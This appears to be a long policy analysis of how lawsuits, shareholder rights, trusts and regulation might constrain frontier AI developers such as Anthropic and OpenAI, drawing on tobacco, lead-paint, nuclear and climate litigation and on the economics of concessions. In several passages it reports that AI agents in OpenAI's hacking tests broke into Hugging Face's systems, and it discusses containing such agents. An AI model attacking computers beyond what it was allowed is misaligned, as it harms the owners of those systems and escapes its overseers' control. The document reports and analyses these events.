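Shareholders of a listed company can usually put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. To do so under the SEC's rule, a person must have held $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic's shares on listing day could qualify in November 2027. Most such votes are advisory, and in October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that companies might be entitled to exclude many advisory proposals.

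Anthropic's founders can block any shareholder proposal on ordinary matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on these matters and belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Any four of them can direct how it votes, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. A proposal for outside safety audits would get only 49.9 per cent even if every other shareholder supported it. The special share lapses after a transition period if the company that owns it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days.

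Ordinary shareholders don't choose most of Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. The trust is therefore a more promising audience for advocates' evidence than shareholders are, though thezvi considers it a sound governance body without a particular focus on AI safety. The founders can also overrule the trust if they have enough support from employees, who hold a separate class of voting shares.

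The same arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster growth. If the founders delayed a model for a year, hostile shareholders could not vote them out. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It needs revenue from new models to pay for these, whoever controls the votes. thezvi also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development alone, so Amodei's listing-day pledge can be read generously or narrowly.

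The listing did give small shareholders a way to enforce Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against its purpose. Delaware normally requires shareholders who sue over this duty to hold 2 per cent of the shares, which at Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion at the offering's $1.1 trillion valuation. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 24,100 shares at $83. Several nonprofits and sympathetic investors could pool that much. They would still struggle to win, because Delaware treats the duty as satisfied if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some person of sound judgment could approve.

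### Whether companies absorb their critics

People who fear AI have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that build it. Critics of those who do have a useful term in "cooptation", which the sociologist Philip Selznick used in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of an American government power company. He meant that an organisation brings possible opponents into its leadership to protect itself. The opponents gain a say in decisions, but also a reason to defend the organisation.

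Coxon made a similar charge against his former colleagues at Anthropic. He thought they understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. That reasoning can justify almost any step, since a company can always blame a careless rival. Salaries and shares add to the pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff made that power unusable. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They were due to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed the letter days after voting to remove Altman.

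Insiders reply that someone has to do the safety work, and that an outsider would not know what to object to. In reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence safe. An employee who had fully adopted the company's outlook would be unlikely to say this in public weeks before its share offering. Paul Christiano likewise criticised OpenAI in the week he joined its nonprofit board.

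A company can tolerate candid critics without letting them change its decisions, so candour is only part of the test. The public record contains many warnings from insiders but few cases in which a warning stopped a release or a training run. There may be more, since companies rarely publish internal disagreements. Coxon's resignation was influential partly because he had worked at two of the companies and partly because people who remained there confirmed what he said. Departures and internal dissent may therefore depend on each other.

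The lawsuits could supply better evidence. If LASST's case reaches discovery, OpenAI's messages from early July may show whether its safety staff objected to restarting the hacking tests and whether anyone with authority listened to them.

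## When legal campaigns have succeeded

American cigarette makers won almost every case against them for forty years, then agreed in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion. Paint makers, nuclear regulators and several governments have also lost to campaigners in court, but many similar suits have failed. Scholars disagree about why some suits succeed and others fail. Their main explanations concern who sues, how much political support the plaintiffs have, what they do with the case outside court, and who pays for it.

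### Four explanations

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter argued that "repeat players", organisations that frequently go to court, have an advantage over "one-shotters", people who go once. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, has specialist lawyers and can withstand losing a case. It can also influence which cases become precedents, by settling those likely to produce a bad rule and fighting those it expects to win. A one-shotter usually accepts a settlement, because a better rule for future plaintiffs is worth little to her. Galanter cited carmakers that could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's claim they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases.

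Galanter offered these ideas as conjectures, but they fit federal appeal court decisions from 1925 to 1988, in which large organisations that litigated repeatedly won much more often than one-shotters with fewer resources. The *Garcia* case also fits, since Character.AI and Google settled before any appeal court could decide whether a chatbot is a product. Galanter thought weaker parties could gain the same advantages by organising. The civil rights group NAACP had done so when it chose clients whose cases would advance its campaign against racial restrictions on housing.

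Rosenberg, in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, defends the pessimistic argument of his book *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts seldom produce major social reform. He argues that existing rights limit what judges can order, that judges depend on the other branches of government, and that they have few means of carrying out their decisions. Epstein (1991), in a review also titled *The Hollow Hope*, lists what Rosenberg thinks a campaign needs to overcome these limits. It needs ample precedent, substantial support in Congress and from the president, and either some public support or little public opposition. It also needs something to bring about compliance, such as rewards, penalties, a market that can supply what the court has allowed, or officials who want to use the order as leverage.

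Rosenberg's best-known evidence concerns *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The proportion had passed 90 per cent by 1973, after Congress threatened to withhold federal money from segregated schools. Access to abortion changed faster after *Roe v. Wade* (1973) because private clinics could provide it without waiting for officials to act. Rosenberg also predicted that overturning *Roe* would reduce the number of legal abortions only modestly. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022 and the national total rose, although many women had to travel to another state.

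These findings apply to only some of the AI litigation. Rosenberg says that suits over unsafe products, including tobacco and asbestos, can have major effects. His doubts apply better to the November request for a freeze, which has little precedent and lacks White House support.

McCann argues in *Rights at Work* that a campaign doesn't need to win in court to succeed. He studied more than a dozen American campaigns for pay equity, which means equal pay for different jobs of equal value, and interviewed over 140 union and feminist activists. Lawsuits helped the activists recruit members and describe low pay as a violation of rights, even where judges ruled against them. In Washington state, a public employees' union won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state then agreed to raises worth about $100 million.

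McCann objects in *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements* that Rosenberg concentrates on what judges decide and neglects how a suit affects employers, journalists and supporters. Rosenberg replies that he looked for such indirect effects after *Brown* and *Roe* and did not find them. He adds that lawsuits take money and people away from political organising. McCann's interviews are good evidence of how activists used litigation but weaker evidence that it made a difference, because people who spent years on a campaign have reason to believe that it mattered. The Washington settlement is stronger evidence, though the union also had bargaining power that a small AI nonprofit lacks.

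*The Rights Revolution* (Epp, 1998) compares the United States, India, Britain and Canada to explain why courts began to protect individual rights. In the mid-1930s, rights other than property rights accounted for less than a tenth of the US Supreme Court's decisions, but by the late 1960s the share was almost 70 per cent. Epp mainly credits what he calls a support structure of advocacy groups, willing lawyers and funding, much of it from government. British courts paid increasing attention to rights despite conservative judges and no written bill of rights. India had a bill of rights and some adventurous judges but weaker support for litigants, and progress there was less consistent.

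In a 2011 reply to other researchers, *The Support Structure as a Necessary Condition for Sustained Judicial Attention*, Epp calls such support a necessary condition. Even well-funded campaigns with this support can lose.

### Tobacco, 1954 to 1998

Smokers and their families filed 125 suits against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1978, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Settlement, Tobacco*. The companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease, and they lost none of these cases. Plaintiffs filed about 200 more suits between 1979 and 1993. A New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeal court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law on cigarette labels preempted some of the claims, and the family dropped the case. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds had said that the companies won by making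 their opponents run out of money.

The campaign recovered when states became the plaintiffs. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating smokers. The companies had told juries that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them, but that defence worked less well against a state that had paid the medical bills. EBSCO's *Tobacco industry settlement* describes the state suits as unlikely to succeed until Florida passed a law in 1994 that helped it sue. Private firms paid for the states' litigation and bore the loss if it failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*.

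Internal documents also strengthened the states' position. A paralegal leaked papers showing that the manufacturer Brown & Williamson had privately recognised decades earlier that nicotine was addictive. Minnesota's lawyers then obtained millions more pages through discovery. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to place the documents in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, and keep them open to the public for ten years (UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*). *The Role of Litigation in Tobacco Control* (Miura, Daynard and Samet, 2006) counts access to these papers among the most significant results of the state suits.

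Forty-six states settled together that November. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, end billboard and cartoon advertising, and dissolve three trade groups. They soon raised cigarette prices by about 45 cents a pack, so smokers bore much of the cost. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 22 per cent in 2003, partly because of the higher prices. But the companies also more than doubled their marketing spending in the five years after the settlement, much of it on discounts.

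The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival. In 2003 Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt if it had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal an Illinois verdict. Many attorneys general, whose states relied on the company's payments, asked for a smaller bond. Advocates who want limits on AI development should therefore be wary of any settlement that pays a state a share of a developer's future revenue.

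Galanter's theory explains the first forty years well. Epp's explains the change better than Rosenberg's or McCann's, because the states could issue subpoenas and had private lawyers to finance their suits. In support of McCann's theory, the losing *Cipollone* suit had already made damaging documents public, but turning such documents into a national settlement took a plaintiff with far more resources.

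### Lead paint

Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, 22 years after the federal government had banned its use in homes. Other Californian cities and counties joined the suit. They argued that the companies' advertising had created a public nuisance across whole communities, so they did not need to show which company had made the paint in a particular house. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund.

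The appeal court upheld the ruling in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, because the plaintiffs had not proved that the companies promoted the paint for interiors after that. The trial judge cut the fund to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Ten cities and counties received money to find and remove lead paint, but it came too late for children who had lived in those houses during the 19 years of litigation.

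The same theory failed in Rhode Island, where the state won a jury verdict in 2006 but its highest court threw it out two years later because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm. OpenAI could not easily make that argument about agents running in its own test. The November plaintiffs have a different problem, since they want a court to halt an industry, while the California judge only had to order a payment.

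### Nuclear licensing after Calvert Cliffs

In the late 1960s, Maryland residents near Chesapeake Bay worried that a planned nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs would discharge hot water into the bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, which the judges in *Heckler* later relied on, took effect in 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, adopted rules that let its licensing boards ignore environmental effects unless someone raised them.

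In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeal court held that the commission had to weigh environmental costs itself at each important stage. The commission did not appeal. It rewrote its rules, issued almost no new licences for about 18 months, and had to reconsider plants already under construction.

The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 anyway and still operates. Reactors became slower and more expensive to build during the 1970s, but inflation, high interest rates and weaker demand for electricity also contributed. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to stop making the commission follow procedures that Congress had not required.

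California's legislature went further than the residents' lawsuit had. In 1976 it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state had based it on economic concerns. If Congress preempts state AI safety laws, states that want to limit AI may similarly need to justify their laws on grounds other than safety.

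The residents could win even though they had no accident to cite, because Congress had given the commission a duty and the commission controlled the licences. Rosenberg would expect this, since a statute supported the court and the agency was willing to comply. As in *Heckler*, the judges could order a study without deciding whether the technology was safe. AI advocates could use the same approach only if a legislature first created a licence for frontier models.

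### Climate cases

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Massachusetts had standing to sue because rising seas were taking its coastline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate emissions from new vehicles, and the Court told it to reconsider that decision on scientific grounds. The agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it set the first national limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions in 2010. The gains depended on who was president, as Rosenberg would predict. The Trump administration moved in 2025 to withdraw the 2009 finding.

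The Dutch environmental group Urgenda won a more direct order. In 2015 a court in The Hague told the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The government closed one coal plant early and restricted others. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, though a mild winter and the pandemic helped. *Urgenda* is the best counterexample to Rosenberg, because the judges made a reluctant government do more. Even so, they took the target from a scientific range, cuts of 25 to 40 per cent, that the government had already accepted for wealthy countries.

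*Held v. Montana* changed less in practice than its reputation suggests. The Montana Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews, but it did not order any cut in emissions. In 2025 the legislature limited what agencies could do with those reviews.

Young plaintiffs filed *Juliana v. United States* in 2015, and the case ended without a trial. They lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2020 and tried again with a later version, which the Supreme Court refused to revive in 2025. Our Children's Trust, a nonprofit law firm, represented the plaintiffs in both *Juliana* and *Held*. In *Held*, the Montana case, it had an explicit constitutional right to a healthy environment and a particular statute for judges to strike down. The contrast supports Epp's point about permanent organisations, because a single group of children could not have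 applied the experience of one case to the other.

### The conditions that recur

Six conditions helped these campaigns: an identifiable injury, an existing legal duty, internal documents, a public ally, a remedy that a court can supervise, and enough time to get a ruling while it could still serve the suit's purpose. The table shows how these conditions apply to the AI cases.

| AI route | Injury | Legal duty | Documents | Public ally | Remedy | Time |
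|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families' chatbot suits | Strong: deaths and illness | Partial: negligence law applies; product status disputed | Partial: families have chat logs; test records need discovery | Partial: states allege similar harm | Strong: damages | Strong: money can follow the harm |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Partial: Hugging Face was the victim; LASST lost staff time | Partial: anti-hacking law, but knowledge disputed | Partial: OpenAI and METR published reports | Strong: California sued over the same attack | Partial: clear ban, but it largely repeats the law | Partial: agents could attack again first |
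| November suit for a freeze | Weak: the main harm lies in the future | Weak: no statute bans more capable models | Partial: executives' warnings and public filings | Partial: some states want narrower limits | Weak: "more capable" has no agreed measure | Weak: needs an early order |
| State suits against OpenAI | Strong for users; partial for catastrophe | Strong for sales; weak for internal research | Strong: states can subpoena before suing | Strong: the state is the plaintiff | Strong for age checks; weak for "aligned" models | Partial: the Meta cases took almost three years |
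| Charity oversight of OpenAI | Not required | Strong: charter duties and the 2025 agreement | Partial: officials can question executives | Strong: two attorneys general | Partial: specific terms, but few automatic penalties | Strong: officials can ask questions now |
| Claim that government must regulate AI | Weak: no particular victim | Weak in America; partial in Europe | Weak: developers hold most of them | Weak: the government is the defendant | Weak: a judge would have to design policy | Weak: *Juliana* lasted ten years |

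Some of these conditions matter more than others. Urgenda won without secret documents, and the Maryland residents won before the plant had harmed anyone. But every successful campaign relied on a recognised legal duty and asked for something a judge could check, such as a payment, an environmental study or a percentage cut in emissions. The November suit is weakest on those two conditions. Limiting the order to hacking tests would strengthen it on both.

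These campaigns are famous partly because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often suits with the same advantages fail. The Rhode Island case failed even though it had an identifiable injury, a public plaintiff and a manageable remedy.

### Whether courts are too slow for AI

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay changes the result of a case. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. In the first months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Over roughly the same period, the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI moved from a dispute about Microsoft's output logs to one about an expert's deposition. By the time a judge decides whether training on copyrighted text is lawful, a ruling against the developers could damage a large part of the economy. He thinks few judges would risk that if the law also supported a milder ruling.

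The one large copyright payment so far is consistent with his view. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but the judge had found a problem only with pirated books, not with training itself.

American federal civil cases that go to trial typically take about three years to get there. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so its main models came out about 15 months apart, with many smaller releases in between. The last column below divides each case's length by 15 months.

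| Case | Started | Result | Months | OpenAI model intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs | Commission's rules, December 1970 | Appeal ruling, July 1971 | 7 | 0.5 |
| *Garcia* | October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 15 | 1.0 |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | August 2024 | Verdict, May 2026 | 21 | 1.4 |
| States v. Meta | October 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 34 | 2.3 |
| State tobacco suits | May 1994 | National settlement, November 1998 | 54 | 3.6 |
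| *Held v. Montana* | March 2020 | Final ruling, December 2024 | 57 | 3.8 |
| *Urgenda* | November 2013 | Final ruling, December 2019 | 73 | 4.9 |
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* | Petition to agency, October 1999 | Supreme Court ruling, April 2007 | 90 | 6.0 |
| California lead paint | March 2000 | Settlement, July 2019 | 232 | 15.5 |

Calvert Cliffs was quick because the appeals court reviewed an agency's written rules and needed no trial. The families suing OpenAI, by contrast, have to prove what happened to each person. The company removed GPT-4o, the model they blame, from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any of their cases had reached a jury. A judgment could still award damages for what that model did, but an order to change it would come too late. Orders that cover a company's testing methods would last longer than orders about one model.

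Advocates can reply that a suit often has effects before judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors before it settled. The public could read Greg Brockman's private notes months before a jury heard Musk's case. A court can also grant a preliminary injunction quickly, as one did for Anthropic against the Defense Department.

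This reply works better for disclosure and consumer protection than for preventing a catastrophe. The companies changed features they could easily give up, and no lawsuit is known to have stopped a frontier training run. Discovery can also be slow. Smokers had been suing for four decades before the Minnesota depositories opened.

The tobacco cases count against one part of Wilf-Townsend's argument, because cigarette makers were already rich and established when the states beat them. But the states won only money and limits on advertising, and the companies could still sell cigarettes. This suggests that an entrenched AI industry might still have to pay for harm, but that a judge would be much less willing to shut it down.

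Wilf-Townsend recommends agency rules, clear liability standards, competent outside auditors and faster court procedures. Most of these require legislators to act, and advocates often sue because legislators have not. But as Rosenberg argues, a blocked legislature does not make a court any more capable of delivering the reform. Legal delay can also discourage the cautious use of AI. Wilf-Townsend points out that hospitals may avoid useful tools until they know who is liable for mistakes, so safety advocates and some companies both have an interest in faster rulings.

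### The cost of losing, and of winning

A failed suit can set a precedent that hurts later ones. If a California appeal court published a ruling that frontier AI development cannot be a public nuisance, the ruling would bind every trial court in the state. It could weaken Rob Bonta's case over the Hugging Face break-in, even though his evidence is stronger than the November plaintiffs'. Developers have reason to seek such a ruling in the weakest case against them and to settle the strongest, as Galanter would expect.

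The NAACP reduced this risk by choosing the order of its cases. It first challenged segregation in graduate and law schools, where the inequality was easy to prove and few white families felt threatened. Those wins supplied precedents for *Brown*. Epstein criticises Rosenberg for treating such precedents as luck when the NAACP had spent years creating them. AI advocates could have waited for a ruling in LASST's narrower case before asking for a freeze, but people who expect a catastrophe soon may feel unable to wait.

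Legal victories can also provoke opponents. After Massachusetts's highest court allowed same-sex marriage in 2003, voters in 13 other states amended their constitutions in 2004 to ban it. Rosenberg treats such reactions as a drawback of litigation. McCann answers that other tactics provoke backlash as well, and that a strong reaction may show that a lawsuit threatens powerful interests. The Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country in 2015, but by then many couples had lived under the new bans for about a decade.

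The suits against gun makers are a closer warning for AI advocates. From 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued the industry over the cost of gun violence, often using public nuisance claims and hoping to repeat the tobacco settlement. Most of the suits failed, and in 2005 Congress passed a law protecting gun makers and dealers from most claims over crimes committed with their products. AI developers could ask for similar protection against suits over what users do with their models. The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary liability law in place, so advocates have reason to watch for any amendment that would change that.

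## Whether AI companies have reason to concede

The cigarette makers signed the national settlement of 1998 before any state had won a verdict against them. They expected a deal to cost less than several more years of trials. AI advocates need developers to make a similar judgment, because no court is likely to order everything the advocates want.

### The cost of giving in and the cost of fighting on

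The political scientist Joseph Luders studied how businesses and officials in the American South responded to the civil rights movement. In *Conclusion*, Luders (2012) argues that two costs largely predict what a movement's target will do. The concession cost is what the target loses by agreeing to the demand, and the disruption cost is what it loses while the campaign continues. A downtown store with many Black customers could lose a lot to a boycott, while a factory that sold its goods in other states lost almost nothing.

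Turner and De Fazio explain that Luders expected one of four typical responses from a target, depending on these costs. The target gives way when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and it resists when the reverse is true. It wavers when both are high and follows what others do when both are low. Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, also counts the costs to third parties, who may press the target to settle. For an AI developer, these third parties could include insurers or the banks and hospitals that buy its models. King (2011) expects disruption to matter especially against corporations, because a few senior managers make the decisions.

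For a lawsuit, the comparison fits into a short formula. A company that cares only about money should concede if

K < qL + D

K is what a company loses by conceding, q is its chance of losing in court, and L is what it loses from a court order against it. D is what it loses from the fight itself, including legal fees, executives' time and the disclosure of embarrassing documents.

A developer will refuse to slow down alone but agree to slow down with its rivals if resisting would cost it more than slowing together but less than slowing alone. As an invented example, suppose a developer would spend $1 billion fighting a case and sees a 5 per cent chance of an adverse order that would cost it $40 billion. The expected cost of resisting is $1 billion + 0.05 × $40 billion, or $3 billion. If the developer limited its own models while rivals carried on, it would lose $8 billion of business, so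 it refuses. A rule that slowed every company equally might cost it only $1 billion, so it accepts.

| Circumstances | Cost of resisting | Limit on one company ($8 billion) | Industry-wide rule ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $3 billion | Refuse | Accept |
| Chance of losing rises to 20% | $9 billion | Accept | Accept |
| Adverse order would cost $200 billion | $11 billion | Accept | Accept |
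| Chance of losing is 1% and the fight costs $100 million | $500 million | Refuse | Refuse |

The developer would accept the unilateral limit only if its chance of losing the case rose above 17.5 per cent. Advocates can try to raise that chance with a stronger legal claim or ask for a smaller concession.

A company may resist a demand even when it would be easy to meet. LASST's order would require little of OpenAI, since it mostly repeats the anti-hacking law, yet OpenAI is fighting the suit. A likely reason is that agreeing to stop "knowingly" breaking into computers would sound like a confession, which California's attorney general and the owners of those computers might use against the company. K therefore has to include the claims that a concession might encourage others to make.

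The formula also works only if conceding ends the whole dispute, and OpenAI faces at least ten states, several nonprofits and many families. If a deal with one state removed only a quarter of the $3 billion cost of resisting, it would save OpenAI $750 million, and the company should pay no more than that for it. A settlement with all the states would be worth much more.

### OpenAI's plea for rules that bind everyone

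When Florida asked OpenAI to limit its new models, OpenAI offered to work on policies for the whole industry. A company in the example would make the same offer, because it would accept the $1 billion rule but refuse the $8 billion one.

Supporting a law also costs a company little when the law is unlikely to pass. If the rule had a 10 per cent chance of passing, supporting it would have an expected cost of only $100 million. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). With Trump in office, an executive could praise federal regulation with little risk of getting it soon. Support for a particular bill with a real chance of passing is better evidence that a company wants regulation, and the companies' record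 on state bills is mixed.

### How a defendant prices a settlement

Similar arithmetic explains when a suit for damages settles. Suppose a family claims $100 million and each side would spend $5 million on a trial. If the family thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain $45 million from a trial after costs, so it won't settle for less. If the company puts the family's chance at 30 per cent, it expects to lose $30 million in damages and spend $5 million on the trial, so it will offer at most $35 million. They go to trial because that is less than the family will accept.

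If the company puts the chance at 45 per cent, it will pay up to $50 million. Any sum between $45 million and $50 million then leaves both sides better off than a trial would. With combined costs of $10 million and a $100 million claim, the two sides can disagree about the chance by up to ten percentage points and still settle.

Discovery can close that gap or widen it. An internal memo might persuade the company to raise its estimate of the family's chance of winning from 30 to 45 per cent. But the family's lawyers will read the memo too. If they now put that chance at 60 per cent, they will want $55 million, and the company's $50 million will no longer be enough.

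A company facing many similar cases can lose more from a verdict than the damages in that one case. Suppose a verdict for this family would add $60 million to what the company pays other claimants. At a 30 per cent chance of losing, that adds $18 million to its expected loss, so it would offer up to $53 million to settle a case it thinks it will probably win. Character.AI and Google may have reasoned this way when they settled with Megan Garcia and other families before trial.

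Developers are less able to settle the nonprofits' suits with money. The nonprofits cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and their supporters would object if they took a donation and left the danger in place. A settlement would have to change the developer's conduct, for example by requiring it to let outsiders test its containment systems. A plaintiff with a 5 per cent chance of winning a freeze might sensibly prefer such a settlement to continuing the suit.

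### Motives that don't depend on losing in court

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to prevent a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so a company can discourage them by giving them part of what they want. Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to campaigners and cost them $30 million to win. If the industry volunteers measures worth $75 million to them, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they have no reason to pay for it.

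The three economists found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because people who join conservation groups may also work for polluters or buy from them. In a simpler example, the video game industry created its own age ratings in 1994 while senators were threatening to impose a federal system, and Congress never passed one.

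A company may also welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to challenge the leading brand. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The charge has some logic, since a large company can spread the cost of testing over more customers. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which spares small firms its heaviest duties, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would want those duties to apply to small firms too.

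Executives may want regulation because they fear a catastrophe. In September Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without a very strong case that humans could keep control of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. But an executive who wants to protect profits has much the same reason to prefer a rule for everyone. If one careful company stops and five others continue, it loses its business and the danger remains. An executive's call for industry-wide rules is therefore weak evidence of whether the motive is fear or money, and what the company gives up on its own is better evidence.

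Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a different account of concessions in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. They argue that unrest had made revolution a real threat, and that promising to spend more on the poor would not have ended it, because everyone knew the rich could break the promise once the unrest was over. Extending the vote made the concession hard to reverse. Other economists think some elites wanted a wider franchise anyway, because they expected it to produce better public services.

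AI executives do not face a revolution, and they do not control Congress as British landowners once controlled Parliament, but the point about promises still applies. The break-ins of summer 2026 brought advocates public attention that may not last, so they should use it to obtain a lasting commitment, such as a statute or a contract like the one Rob Bonta obtained after OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in charge.

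### What makes conceding expensive

The employees who signed the July letter on slowing AI development acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Customers can move to a better model within days, and researchers may prefer to work at the company that is ahead.

A delay could also cost investors money. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a year's delay cut that valuation by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose $70 billion on paper, far more than the $8 billion in the example. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This spares the company some short-term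 pressure, but private investors want growth too.

Chinese competitors make even an industry-wide American rule more expensive. If the $1 billion rule also let foreign companies take $3 billion of the developer's business, it would cost $4 billion, more than the $3 billion cost of resisting. To meet this objection, Amodei proposed slowing China's progress as well and widening the American lead. Chinese state media treated the proposal as an attempt to hold back a competitor, according to Tom's Hardware, and *China Daily* wrote that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global". His plan to reassure American companies may therefore make Chinese cooperation less likely.

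### The antitrust suit over pacing the frontier

Developers who try to avoid this problem by slowing down together can break competition law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all of the companies' paying US subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

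Most of the alleged agreement happened in public. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably on the day Amodei published. Huamani noted that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors who act alike have not necessarily agreed to do so. The companies can say that their leaders were debating a policy, and that none of them promised to delay a particular model. On 29 September OpenAI announced a large set of new products, which doesn't look like a slowdown. Altman's reply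 to Amodei is less helpful to the defence, because he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work", although he may have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition. Agreements about the pace of research can also be unlawful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. A shared method for containing AI agents during tests would be easier to defend than an agreed date for the next model, since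 courts often allow industries to set technical standards.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue, and Congress would have to pass a law to block those suits. Private antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 30 million people for a year, they would lose $360 million, and the companies could owe $1.08 billion. That would roughly double the cost of slowing together in the example.

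The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the advocates' worst fear, and said AI "could kill us all" if private companies set safety rules among themselves. If he wins, developers can still lawfully slow down together by asking Congress for a law that slows them all and obeying it if it passes. The Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even one that restricts competition. The suit therefore gives companies that want a slowdown another reason to seek legislation, though reluctant companies can use it as an excuse to do nothing in the meantime.

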